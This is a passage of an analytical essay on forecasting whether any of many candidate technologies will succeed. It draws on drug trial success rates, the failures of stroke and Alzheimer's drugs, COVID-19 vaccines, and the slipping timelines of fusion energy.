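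Success rates have also moved a lot over time. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates*, put the chance of getting from Phase I to launch at 16.4 percent in 1996–1999, 7.5 percent in 2008–2011 and 11.6 percent in 2012–2014. Wong and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery. They also found that rates in different disease areas rose and fell together, and took this as a sign of some common cause. Drug candidates therefore share an uncertain hit rate. Someone who assumed in 1999 that the rate would stay at 16.4 percent would have given twenty new drugs a 0.97 chance of at least one success. At 7.5 percent the chance was 0.79, the same as for about nine drugs at the earlier rate.

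Part of the more recent fall may come from companies giving up on weak drugs sooner. According to Chancellor, the Phase I success rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent in 2021–2023. Companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs that a drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. That change alone should have raised success rates in Phases II and III, but those fell too, though by less.

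### Four times as many drugs in development

Citeline, the company Chancellor works for, counts the drugs in development worldwide every January. Its *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) gives 5,995 for 2001, 23,875 for 2025 and 22,940 for 2026. If the number of drugs in development were a good guide to the number that succeed, approvals should have risen roughly in proportion, with a lag of perhaps ten years, since clinical development takes eight to ten years.

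FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives the number of novel drugs, meaning those with active ingredients not previously approved in the United States, that the agency's drug centre approved in each year from 2016. There were 46 in 2025. Matching each year's approvals with the pipeline ten years earlier gives:

| Approval years | Average approvals a year | Average pipeline ten years earlier | Approvals per 1,000 drugs in the pipeline |
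|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 45.6 | 8,740 | 5.2 |
| 2021–2025 | 47.4 | 10,850 | 4.4 |

The pipeline grew by 24 percent and approvals by 4 percent. Comparing approvals with the pipeline in the same year gives a steeper fall, from 2.9 to 2.2 approvals per thousand drugs.

Over a longer period, approvals did rise along with the number of candidates, but less than proportionately. The FDA reports an average of 38 novel approvals a year since 2007 and about 47 a year since 2016, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. Approvals therefore rose by about 60 percent between the two periods, while the average pipeline grew by 83 percent.

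These ratios are not hit rates, because Citeline counts the drugs in development on one date each year, and a drug that stays in development for ten years is counted ten times. If development slows down, the count grows even if drugs enter at the same rate. That may explain some of the recent growth, since Roland reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

The count also mixes candidates with very different chances. In 2026, 10,929 of the 22,940 drugs were preclinical, and another 1,843 were already on sale somewhere and in development for further uses or markets. Large drugmakers usually announce a programme only once it reaches human trials (Fierce Biotech, *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, 2026), so the preclinical figure mostly reflects small companies.

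The apparent peak in 2025 is largely a counting error. Citeline rebuilt its data systems in 2024 and temporarily stopped its annual check for drugs with no recent reported activity, so too many stayed on the list. It then cleared much of the backlog during 2025. As a result, the preclinical count fell by 14 percent and the total shrank, even though the number of drugs in Phases I to III rose from 8,898 to 9,452. Lloyd thinks the whole pipeline has probably stayed fairly flat in the past few years.

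Finally, the pipeline count is worldwide, but the approval count covers only the United States. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched anywhere in 2025, 30 of them only in China. Dividing by the 4,488 new drugs that entered Citeline's database that year gives a success rate of 1.8 percent from first listing. But most drugs launched in 2025 entered the database years earlier, when the pipeline was smaller. If entries in 2015 were smaller by the same proportion as the pipeline, the rate is about 3.3 percent. This rough estimate is a better guide than the Phase I rate for a technology whose candidates have worked only in the laboratory.

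The two forecasting methods now give clearly different predictions. If approvals continued at 4.4 a year per thousand drugs in the pipeline ten years earlier, the FDA's drug centre would approve about 68 novel drugs a year in 2026–2030, nearly 50% more than in the previous five years. The IQVIA Institute instead uses the late-stage pipeline and historical success rates, and expects 350–400 new substances to launch worldwide over the next five years, roughly the same as the 388 launched in the last five. The second forecast is more credible because it gives little weight to the early-stage candidates that make up most of the list.

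### The fall in approvals per dollar

The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell for about sixty years, halving about every nine years for a total drop of roughly 80-fold since 1950, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Jack Scannell and colleagues described the trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards in a reference to Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

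"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" proposed four main causes. A new drug has to improve on the good, cheap drugs that already exist. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and spending more. They overestimated how far molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve a drug's chances in human trials.

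The last cause bears directly on the argument from many candidates. Automated laboratories let companies make and screen far more compounds, though that was little use if the compounds acted on the wrong proteins. Companies started with more candidates, but the odds of success did not improve.

The decline in approvals per dollar levelled off around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues argued in 2020 that the main reason was better information, which helped companies choose targets and drop weak drugs earlier. Approvals per dollar are still far below their old level, though. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite research spending of $6.1 billion per new drug at leading companies.

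### Better candidates or more of them

Human genetics offers a way to measure how much the quality of candidates matters. Some people are born with a version of a gene that makes its protein more or less active. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, that is evidence that a drug acting on the same protein would affect the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. Only 7.3 percent of the pairings had genetic support. Among the pairings that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to launch.

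The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, where a drug has to show that it works. It rose to 3.7 times when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited diseases, where researchers can usually be more confident about which gene is responsible. Among disease areas, it was more than 3 times for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases.

Suppose a drug without genetic support has a 6 percent chance of success and one with it has a 15.6 percent chance. Ten independent candidates with support then have an 82 percent chance of at least one success. Without support, it takes about 27 candidates to reach the same chance, and nearly all of them would fail.

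Drug companies had not moved far towards targets with genetic support. Minikel and colleagues found such support for 4.8 percent of the target–disease pairs in active trials and 4.2 percent of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is the long delay between a genetic discovery and a drug based on it, with the first trial coming on average 13 years after the discovery and approval after 21 years.

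The 2.6 figure may also overstate what a company would gain by choosing drugs for their genetic support. Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had started, so the study shows that successful drugs tend to have such support, but not how well drugs chosen for it would do. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises the same doubt about earlier studies of this kind.

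The evidence for other ways of picking candidates is weaker. Wong and colleagues found a 10.3 percent success rate for programmes that used biological markers to select patients and 5.5 percent for the rest, but the difference disappeared when they added trials that were testing new markers. Roland reports that drugs developed with AI at small companies passed Phase I 75 percent of the time in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for comparable drugs, though the sample was small. Their Phase II rates were about the same as those of comparable drugs, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. If the 75 percent held and Chancellor's rates applied to the later stages, the chance of approval from Phase I would be 10.6 percent instead of 6.7.

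A company can also raise its hit rate by choosing easier problems. Chancellor points out that if every programme were designed to succeed, companies would develop only close copies of existing drugs. A forecaster who needs a large improvement should therefore be wary of a high hit rate that comes from small improvements.

Type 2 diabetes illustrates how much the quality of a list can vary. Two recent large studies raised the number of genes linked to the disease by genome-wide surveys from 217 to 862. These surveys compare the DNA of many people with and without the disease. Among the genes found this way that have no other genetic support, three are targets of drugs now on sale. Four of the 19 genes known from rare inherited conditions related to the disease are targets of such drugs.

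## Looking for a shared cause of failure: stroke, Alzheimer's and vaccines

A long list of candidate drugs helps less if they all face the same obstacle, so a forecaster who knows the average success rate of new drugs still has to check whether they do. Stroke, Alzheimer's disease and COVID-19 have all attracted long lists of candidates. Almost all the stroke and Alzheimer's candidates failed, while dozens of COVID-19 vaccines reached the public.

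### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Some cells die within minutes, but others nearby can survive for hours on a reduced blood supply. For decades researchers have looked for drugs that would keep those cells alive, an approach they call neuroprotection.

O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, tried to list every candidate treatment. They searched a medical database and the reference lists of the papers they found, and took results from about 3,500 papers published between 1957 and 2003. They scored each experiment by whether the treated animals or cells did significantly better than untreated ones, about the same, or worse. Doctors had given 114 of the treatments to stroke patients, and the other 912 had been tested only in the laboratory.

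In the laboratory, treatment beat no treatment in 62 percent of the experiments in which researchers blocked a single artery, 70 percent of those in which they starved the whole brain of blood or oxygen, and 74 percent of those on cultured cells. In the single-artery experiments, the treatments that doctors had tried in patients reduced the damaged area by 31.3 percent on average, against 24.4 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors often hadn't waited for the animal results. For 51 percent of the 114 treatments tried in patients, the first report of use in patients came out before the first report of a single-artery experiment.

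O'Collins and colleagues also sorted the treatments into ten classes by how they were supposed to act, such as blocking the brain chemical glutamate or neutralising free radicals, and no class stood out. The more ways researchers had tested a drug, the closer its average benefit tended to be to about 25 percent. One explanation is that the experiments were biased towards positive results.

The 1,026 candidates on the list include some successes, because O'Collins and colleagues counted anything that researchers had tested in a model of stroke. The ones that succeeded were drugs that dissolve the clot. Doctors have used one of them, alteplase, for stroke since its approval in 1996. Li and Wang (2026) report in *Advances in Reperfusion Therapy and Cytoprotection for Acute Ischemic Stroke* that two others on the list, tenecteplase and prourokinase, have since matched it in large trials. All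 three drugs rely on the assumption that restoring the blood supply saves brain tissue, as does thrombectomy, in which doctors pull the clot out mechanically. In 2015 five trials showed that thrombectomy improved on clot-dissolving drugs alone when the clot was in a large artery.

Nobody could have predicted this from the laboratory scores. Alteplase did better than no treatment in only 52 of 101 single-artery experiments, a below-average rate. The free-radical scavenger NXY-059 did so in 24 of 29, and O'Collins and colleagues named it among the best performers. Alteplase scored low partly because many experimenters block the artery with a thread, which no drug can dissolve.

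*Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found that more than a third of the early patient trials it covered were positive, but that no Phase III trial had convincingly shown a benefit. *Beyond Recanalization* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews the likely reasons. Experimenters mostly used young, healthy male rodents, while stroke patients tend to be old and to have other illnesses. Many experimenters also gave the drug before blocking the artery or within minutes of doing so, while patients first have to reach a hospital and have a scan. By then the process the drug was meant to stop may be over. These are shared obstacles because they would affect any neuroprotectant, whatever its mechanism.

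If one of these problems were the whole obstacle, a drug that avoided it should work. Several later trials amount to tests of that idea:

- NXY-059 met all ten of the criteria that O'Collins and colleagues used to judge how widely researchers had tested a drug in animals, including delayed treatment and old or sick animals. Its first large trial was positive, but the second did not confirm the result, as *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* recounts.
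- The FAST-MAG trial dealt with the delay. Ambulance crews gave magnesium to patients on the way to hospital. More than 1,700 people took part, and the drug did not improve their recovery.
- Nelonemdaz acts on two processes at once, which answers the complaint that one-target drugs are too narrow. It made no difference among the 496 patients of the RODIN trial.
- Nerinetide failed overall in a 2020 trial of 1,105 thrombectomy patients, but it seemed to help those who had not also received alteplase, which may break it down. A second trial therefore left out anyone given a clot-dissolver. Of its 850 patients, 45 percent of those on nerinetide and 46 percent of those on a placebo could live independently after 90 days.

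A third nerinetide trial, in ambulances, also missed its goal. *Efficacy and Safety of Nerinetide in Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients* (Khurram, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) pooled all three trials, with 2,462 patients, and found no gain in recovery and a borderline fall in deaths. Either several obstacles operate at once, or researchers had not yet identified the main one. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* suggests what the main one might be. In rodents, the damage keeps growing after blood flow returns, so a drug can still limit it, but in most patients there may be little for a drug to save once doctors have fully reopened the artery.

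Since then some neuroprotectants have done better. *Adjuvant neuroprotective therapies for acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Wang and Ye 2026) reviews the trials of edaravone dexborneol, which combines a free-radical scavenger with a second compound that may reduce inflammation. In a trial of 914 patients, 64.4 percent of those who took it recovered with little or no disability, against 54.7 percent on a placebo. In a trial of about 1,360 thrombectomy patients, 55.0 percent of those who received it before the procedure could live independently afterwards, against 49.6 percent of those who did not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A smaller trial of 200 patients, which tested the drug after thrombectomy, found no clear benefit. Butylphthalide raised the share of good outcomes from 44.0 to 56.7 percent among 1,216 patients, and the antibiotic minocycline raised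 the share with little or no disability from 47.4 to 52.6 percent among 1,724.

The gains are small. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-informed neuroprotection in acute ischemic stroke treated with thrombectomy*, pooled nine trials of six drugs in 4,420 thrombectomy patients and estimated about three extra independent patients per hundred treated. They don't regard this as proof that neuroprotection works as a class. By comparison, thrombectomy gave an extra 33 independent patients per hundred in DAWN, a trial of late treatment. The large positive trials of the newer drugs also all took place in China. If something about patients or care there explains the results, several of these drugs could fail together in trials elsewhere.

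### Alzheimer's disease

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found 413 Alzheimer's trials of 244 compounds on the US government's public register from 2002 to 2012. They found one approval, for memantine, which treats symptoms but does not slow the disease, and put the failure rate at 99.6 percent.

That famous figure is somewhat too high because Cummings and colleagues counted compounds still in Phases I and II as failures, though they left out the 14 still in Phase III. Their figure for Phase III alone, one approval from 54 compounds, avoids this problem because it includes only compounds whose trials had ended. Even so, if each of the 230 compounds in the main calculation had independently had the average drug programme's 6.7 percent chance of approval, we would expect about 15 approvals.

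A low hit rate doesn't by itself show that the candidates failed for one reason, since each might have had a small, independent chance of working. The evidence for a shared cause is in what the compounds targeted. Of 146 compounds meant to slow Alzheimer's, 70 were aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in plaques in patients' brains. Another 62 were meant to protect brain cells more generally, and only 13 were aimed at tau, a protein that forms tangles inside them. Cummings and colleagues pointed out that no class of drug had yet shown that acting on amyloid helped patients, although it had helped many animals.

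The US has since approved three antibodies that clear amyloid. Aducanumab received provisional approval in June 2021, lecanemab received full approval in July 2023, and donanemab followed in 2024. In lecanemab's main trial, which measured memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, patients on the drug worsened by 0.45 points (27 percent) less over 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference in donanemab's main trial was 0.7 points, or 29 percent.

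Researchers disagree about whether patients would notice. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded in April 2026 that such antibodies had a "trivial" effect on cognition and the severity of dementia. Its review covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants, according to Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*. The average difference was 0.85 points on a cognitive test with a maximum of at least 70, according to Lasserson and Sarkar (2026) in *Competing values, conflicting views*. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, object that the review averages drugs that act on different forms of amyloid. *Beyond the Cochrane review* makes the same objection, explaining that some of the failed antibodies bind single amyloid molecules, while the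 approved ones attack the plaques.

If the critics are right, "aimed at amyloid" was too broad a category, because the assumption that failed was only that removing loose amyloid molecules would help. The plaque-clearing drugs did not depend on that assumption.

The failures also extend well beyond amyloid. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) classified 497 Phase II and III trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026. Of these, 153, or 31 percent, targeted amyloid. The others targeted brain signalling chemicals, inflammation, metabolism, blood vessels, tau and many other things, and Guth reports that nearly all of them failed too. Several recent drugs with new mechanisms were shown to act on their intended targets but didn't help patients.

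Guth blames companies and funding bodies for sticking to failing ideas, and the article is more a polemic than a neutral count. It treats lecanemab and donanemab as near-failures, partly because even a drug that completely halted the disease would fall short of published thresholds for a meaningful change in mild dementia. That is at least as good a reason to doubt the thresholds as to doubt the drugs. But Guth's explanation for why so many different drugs failed is plausible. Changes in the brain begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, and most trials enrolled people who already had symptoms. If treatment at that stage comes too late, drugs would mostly fail whatever their mechanism. Early evidence from people with inherited Alzheimer's supports this. An amyloid antibody that had failed in patients with symptoms may have delayed dementia in people who started it before symptoms, though the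 later stage of that study had no placebo group.

Companies have since pursued a wider range of targets. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer’s Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) lists 158 drugs in 192 trials, aimed at 17 aspects of the disease. Over ten years, amyloid's share fell from 33 percent to about 20 percent, while inflammation and tau each rose from 6 percent to about 20 percent. The tau figure is doubtful, because the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (2026) reports that 75 percent of trials target neither amyloid nor tau. If amyloid accounts for 18 percent, as the lead author's university, UNLV (2026), reports, tau would account for less than 10 percent.

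The best news from outside the amyloid group comes from diranersen, a tau drug. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks, patients on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38 percent less than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. Bell (2026) notes in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs* that nobody knows why higher doses did no better. This is also a Phase II result, and stroke researchers had many positive results at that stage. If diranersen succeeds in Phase III, the other tau drugs will be more likely to work, and there will be less reason to think that treatment after symptoms always comes too late.

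### COVID-19 vaccines

Shared assumptions can also make candidates succeed together. At the end of March 2023 the World Health Organization listed 183 COVID-19 vaccines in human trials and another 199 in earlier development. By December 2022, 50 vaccines had authorisation in at least one country, according to a tracker run by researchers at McGill University, and the WHO had approved 11 for emergency use. Fifty out of 183 is 27 percent, close to the 33 percent that Wong and colleagues found for vaccines against infectious diseases in general. The 27 percent figure probably understates how many would have worked, since many developers gave up once rivals had supplied the market.

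The COVID-19 vaccines used very different technologies. Some delivered genetic instructions as messenger RNA, some used a harmless virus to carry a gene, and others contained a purified protein or the whole inactivated coronavirus. But almost all of them relied on teaching the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Researchers had good reasons to trust that target in early 2020. They had already studied the spike proteins of two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, so the immune system could evidently defeat the virus. By contrast, the body almost never clears HIV, which still had no licensed vaccine after more than thirty years of work.

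When Pfizer and BioNTech reported in November 2020 that their vaccine prevented more than 90 percent of cases, the result was also evidence about every other vaccine that targeted the spike protein. Moderna reported a similar result a week later, and vaccines based on other technologies followed within months.

Most of the Covid-19 vaccine failures had causes specific to one product. The University of Queensland dropped its vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Merck abandoned two that produced weak immune responses. CureVac's messenger RNA vaccine was only about 48 percent effective in 2021, although it encoded much the same spike protein as the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Many scientists suspected that its dose or chemistry was the cause. None of these failures gave a forecaster much reason to doubt the other vaccines.

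The successes were still not independent, though. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 with a heavily altered spike protein, protection against infection fell sharply across the vaccines designed for the original virus.

### Grouping candidates by assumption

Based on these cases, a forecaster can list what must be true for each candidate to work, apart from the competence of its developers, and group candidates that depend on the same uncertain assumption. They can then estimate the probability that each group's assumption is true and, if it is, the chance that an individual candidate in the group would succeed.

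Suppose that each assumption has a 25 percent chance of being true, and that each candidate whose assumption is true has a 40 percent chance of success. Every candidate then has a 10 percent chance overall, as in the earlier examples with twenty candidates. If the assumptions are independent of one another, the result depends mainly on how many there are:

| How twenty candidates are grouped | Chance of at least one success | Effective number |
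|---|---|---|
| Twenty assumptions, one candidate each | 0.88 | 20 |
| Five assumptions, four candidates each | 0.71 | 11.6 |
| One assumption behind sixteen, four others separate | 0.51 | 6.7 |
| One assumption behind all twenty | 0.25 | 2.7 |

With five groups, the chance cannot exceed 0.76, however many candidates they contain. In the third row, a seventeenth candidate in the big group would add almost nothing, while one new candidate with its own assumption would raise the chance from 0.51 to 0.56. A field like Alzheimer's research before 2014 spent most of its budget on candidates that shared an assumption with many others.

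The hard part is choosing the right assumption to group candidates by. Sorting by mechanism is easy because developers describe their products that way, but it would have put the stroke drugs into ten groups. Nearly all the neuroprotectants depended on patients still having brain cells that could be saved when they received the drug. By that standard, the list had about two groups, the drugs that protect cells and the drugs that restore blood flow. Sorting the COVID-19 vaccines by technology would have given at least four groups, which was useful for thinking about manufacturing problems but not about whether the spike protein was a good target.

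To decide whether two candidates belong in the same group, a forecaster can ask whether the failure of one would lower the estimate for the other. In the example above, a candidate's chance of success falls from 10 percent to 6.7 percent after one other member of its group fails, and to about 1 percent after five fail. It rises to 40 percent after one succeeds. Candidates belong in the same group if one's result would change the other's estimate by that much. A failure that wouldn't change it at all, like the Queensland vaccine's HIV problem, should count as a separate risk.

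### Whether dependence is visible only in hindsight

A sceptic can reply that anyone can find a common thread in a list of failures afterwards. The stroke record partly supports this, because researchers offered one diagnosis after another, and drugs that avoided the diagnosed fault also failed. An explanation should also distinguish the failures from the successes. Testing in young rodents does not, because researchers tested alteplase, which succeeded, that way too.

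Guth offers evidence against the sceptic by checking what scientists had published when each of the 12 largest Alzheimer's trials began. Eleven of the 12 tested amyloid drugs, and a rival theory of the disease was already in print when each one began. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some rival theory is nearly always in print, and drugs based on several of the ones Guth lists, including theories about inflammation and metabolism, later failed as well. The 2014 warning by Cummings and colleagues is better evidence, because they identified the concentration on amyloid and the lack of proof for it years before many of the trials ended. Even they could not have known that a few plaque-clearing antibodies would succeed in trials.

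A forecaster can know in advance which candidates depend on the same assumption. Vaccine developers knew in early 2020 that nearly all of them were using the spike protein, and drug companies knew that many of them were targeting amyloid. Neither group knew whether its assumption was true, but the calculation needs only a probability for each assumption. The forecaster should write down the groups of candidates and the probabilities before the results arrive, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.

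An assumption can be so widely shared that nobody thinks to list it, such as the assumption in most Alzheimer's trials that treatment could start after the first symptoms. A count of groups will therefore usually be too high, and it is sensible to allow for an unlisted obstacle. With five groups of four, a 20 percent chance of an obstacle that blocks every group lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.71 to 0.57.

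## Checking the dates: fusion energy

Even when one technique on a list works, it may work decades after the forecast date. Physicists began work on fusion power plants in the early 1950s, and 56 companies now have their own designs, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and fast neutrons. Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall.

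### What a fusion plant must achieve

In 1955 the engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for a useful fusion plant. Physicists now usually combine them into one number:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma takes to lose its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that an ideal deuterium–tritium plasma at about 160 million degrees needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ to release as much energy as it absorbs. At 2.9 × 10²¹ it ignites and stays hot without outside heating. (The units are particles per cubic metre, thousands of electronvolts, and seconds, multiplied together.)

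Density can be traded for confinement time, but neither can be traded for temperature. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, which squeezes magnetised fuel, has exceeded 10²¹, but its plasma was only about 30 million degrees, which is too cold to ignite even with perfect insulation.

Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A gain above 1 is a milestone for physicists but does not make a power station, because a plant loses energy when it turns electricity into heating and again when it turns heat back into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give the ratio of electricity sold to electricity used by the plant as

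heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

They assume that both kinds of plant generate electricity with an efficiency of 0.4, and that heating has an efficiency of 0.7 in magnetic machines and 0.1 in laser machines. Under these assumptions, a magnetic plant covers its own electricity use at a gain of about 2.6, and a laser plant at 24. They estimate that a plant needs a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers to have enough electricity left over to sell.

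### The families of candidates

A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber, using outside magnets and a strong current through the plasma. A stellarator holds the plasma with twisted magnets and no large current. A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with stronger fields at the ends, which reflect most escaping particles. In a pinch, a current through the plasma creates the field that squeezes it. Laser fusion crushes a small fuel pellet so fast that it burns before it can fly apart. Magneto-inertial hybrids magnetise the fuel and then compress it.

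Pinches were early favourites. British scientists announced in January 1958 that their pinch machine, ZETA, had probably achieved fusion, and withdrew the claim within months. Princeton preferred stellarators until 1969, when a Soviet tokamak, T-3, reached a triple product 200 times that of Princeton's Model C. Princeton rebuilt Model C as a tokamak the next year, and most of the world's programmes then switched to tokamaks too.

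The US government spent $372 million on the Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore, California, and shut it down in 1986, just after it was finished and before anyone had run an experiment. Mirrors were far behind tokamaks by the triple product, which in 1984 was about 400,000 times smaller in Livermore's previous mirror than in the best tokamak. But the immediate reason for shutting the facility was budget cuts, so the closure is weak evidence about whether a large mirror would have worked, and a forecaster shouldn't count it as if it were a failed drug trial.

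Companies have revived nearly all of these ideas. The table shows the best published results for the magnetic and hybrid families and the number of companies working on each. The results come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), and the company counts come from *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), a survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the industry's trade body.

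| Family | Best triple product, in units of 10¹⁸ | Machine and year | Companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 790 | TFTR, 1995 | 3 |
| Stellarator | 62 | Wendelstein 7-X, 2017 | 9 |
| Spherical tokamak (a more compact shape) | 6.3 | ST40, 2022 | 4 |
| Mirror | 1.3 | GOL-3, 2007 | 3 |
| Z-pinch | 1.2 | FuZE, 2022 | 2 |
| Field-reversed configuration (a self-contained plasma ring) | 0.23 | C-2W, 2021 | 3 |
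| Magnetised target fusion (a hybrid) | 0.038 | PCS, 2018 | 3 |

The ideal break-even figure is 460 in these units. TFTR exceeded it but still had a gain well below 1, because its plasma was about three times hotter than the ideal and much less uniform. The pinch falls short of break-even by a factor of about 400, the plasma ring by 2,000 and the magnetised target by 12,000. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private companies chose approaches with weaker results because they expected the plants to be cheaper or easier to sell. Most candidates on the list are therefore far behind the leaders.

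### Fast progress, a long pause, and ignition

The best tokamak triple product rose about 40,000-fold between T-3 in 1969 and Princeton's TFTR in 1995, doubling roughly every 20 months. Someone extending that trend in 1995 would have predicted ignition around 1998. Thirty years later, no tokamak had beaten the 1995 figure, according to Wurzel and Hsu's update. The best scientific gain in a tokamak, 0.63, dates from 1997, when the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating.

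Tokamak research continued. JET released a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse in 2021 and 69 in 2023. Its gains were only 0.33 and 0.37 because its operators were testing long pulses. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes, and a few months later the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X set a triple-product record for long pulses. But earlier progress had come largely from building bigger machines, and the next big one, the international tokamak ITER in France, was still under construction.

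Laser fusion was the first approach to pass a gain of 1, after trailing far behind other approaches. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California reached a gain of about 0.01 in 2013 and 0.69 in August 2021. On 5 December 2022 it reached 1.5, and in April 2025 it reached 4.13, releasing 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light. A plant with a gain of 4.13 would recover only about a fifth of the electricity it used, even if its lasers had Wurzel and Hsu's efficiency of 0.1, which is at least ten times that of NIF's lasers.

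In 1997 most physicists would have picked the tokamak to pass a gain of 1 first. Tokamaks stalled and another family of techniques passed it instead, so having several families on the list was useful. But this happened 25 years after JET, a tokamak, had come within a factor of two of that gain.

### Forecast dates since the 1980s

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about when fusion would arrive, and fitted curves to them. On their curve for the first plant to supply a grid, fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years before the paper, 28.3 twenty years before, 27.8 ten years before and 17.8 at the time of writing. They conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong.

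Converted to calendar dates, those gaps mean that scientists in about 1993 expected the first fusion plant in 2012. By 2003 they expected it in 2031, and by 2013 in 2041. The expected date slipped by 29 years over those two decades, but it was still 2041 in 2023.

The curve is weak evidence for much more than that. A straight line fitted to the same data has no statistically significant slope. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke, such as "fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", and Takeda and colleagues entered these as forecasts of 30, 40 or 50 years. Takeda also works for a fusion start-up.

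The dates in some fusion forecasts have now passed. A 1989 report put fusion 10 or 20 years away, a 2005 article gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article put commercial fusion electricity probably ten years away. All three were wrong. Forecasters who gave only an earliest date did better. In 1989 a committee led by the physicist John Holdren put large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and probably after 2030.

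Turchi, who has worked on plasmas for 60 years, gives a different version of the joke in *Fusion power's future* (2022). Turchi heard in briefings that a reactor was 10 years away when the research programme was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20, and 30 years away when it was 30.

### What companies promise now

The number of candidates has grown quickly. The Fusion Industry Association surveyed 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026, of which 48 percent use magnetic confinement, 21 percent inertial confinement (mostly lasers) and 14 percent hybrids, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The companies raised $4.48 billion of their $14.24 billion total in the year to July 2026. Six companies joined the survey that year and three withdrew, according to CleanTech Alliance's *The 2026 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2026).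 The report's 2025 edition lists about two dozen specific designs.

Expected dates have moved much less. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that just over two-thirds of companies surveyed in 2021 expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s. In 2026, 71 percent expected it "by the 2030s". That phrase could mean the start or the end of the decade, so it is hard to tell whether confidence has risen since 2025, when 53 percent expected grid power by 2035 and 84 percent by 2040.

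The 2025 survey also suggests that companies are more hopeful about themselves than about the field. Of the 41 companies that gave a date for themselves, 31 expected to deliver power to the grid by 2035. Of the 45 that answered a more general question, only 24 expected any company to have done so by then. The association points out that the same companies did not all answer both questions, but this could explain the whole gap only if at least seven of the eight companies that skipped the general question were among the 31. A company's date for itself is partly a message to investors, so a forecaster should give more weight to what the company expects of the field.

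Past schedules show how far such dates tend to slip:

| Goal | Schedule set in | Date then expected | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition at NIF | 2009 | 2012 | 2022 |
| Deuterium–tritium operation at ITER | 2016 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Net fusion energy from SPARC | 2021 | 2025 | 2027 |
| General Fusion's Lawson programme | 2023 | 2026 | 2028 |

The waits have grown to between 1.2 and 4.3 times their original length, and three of the four goals are still in the future, so their waits may grow further. At SPARC's ratio of 1.5, a plant that a company now promises for 2033 would open in 2037.

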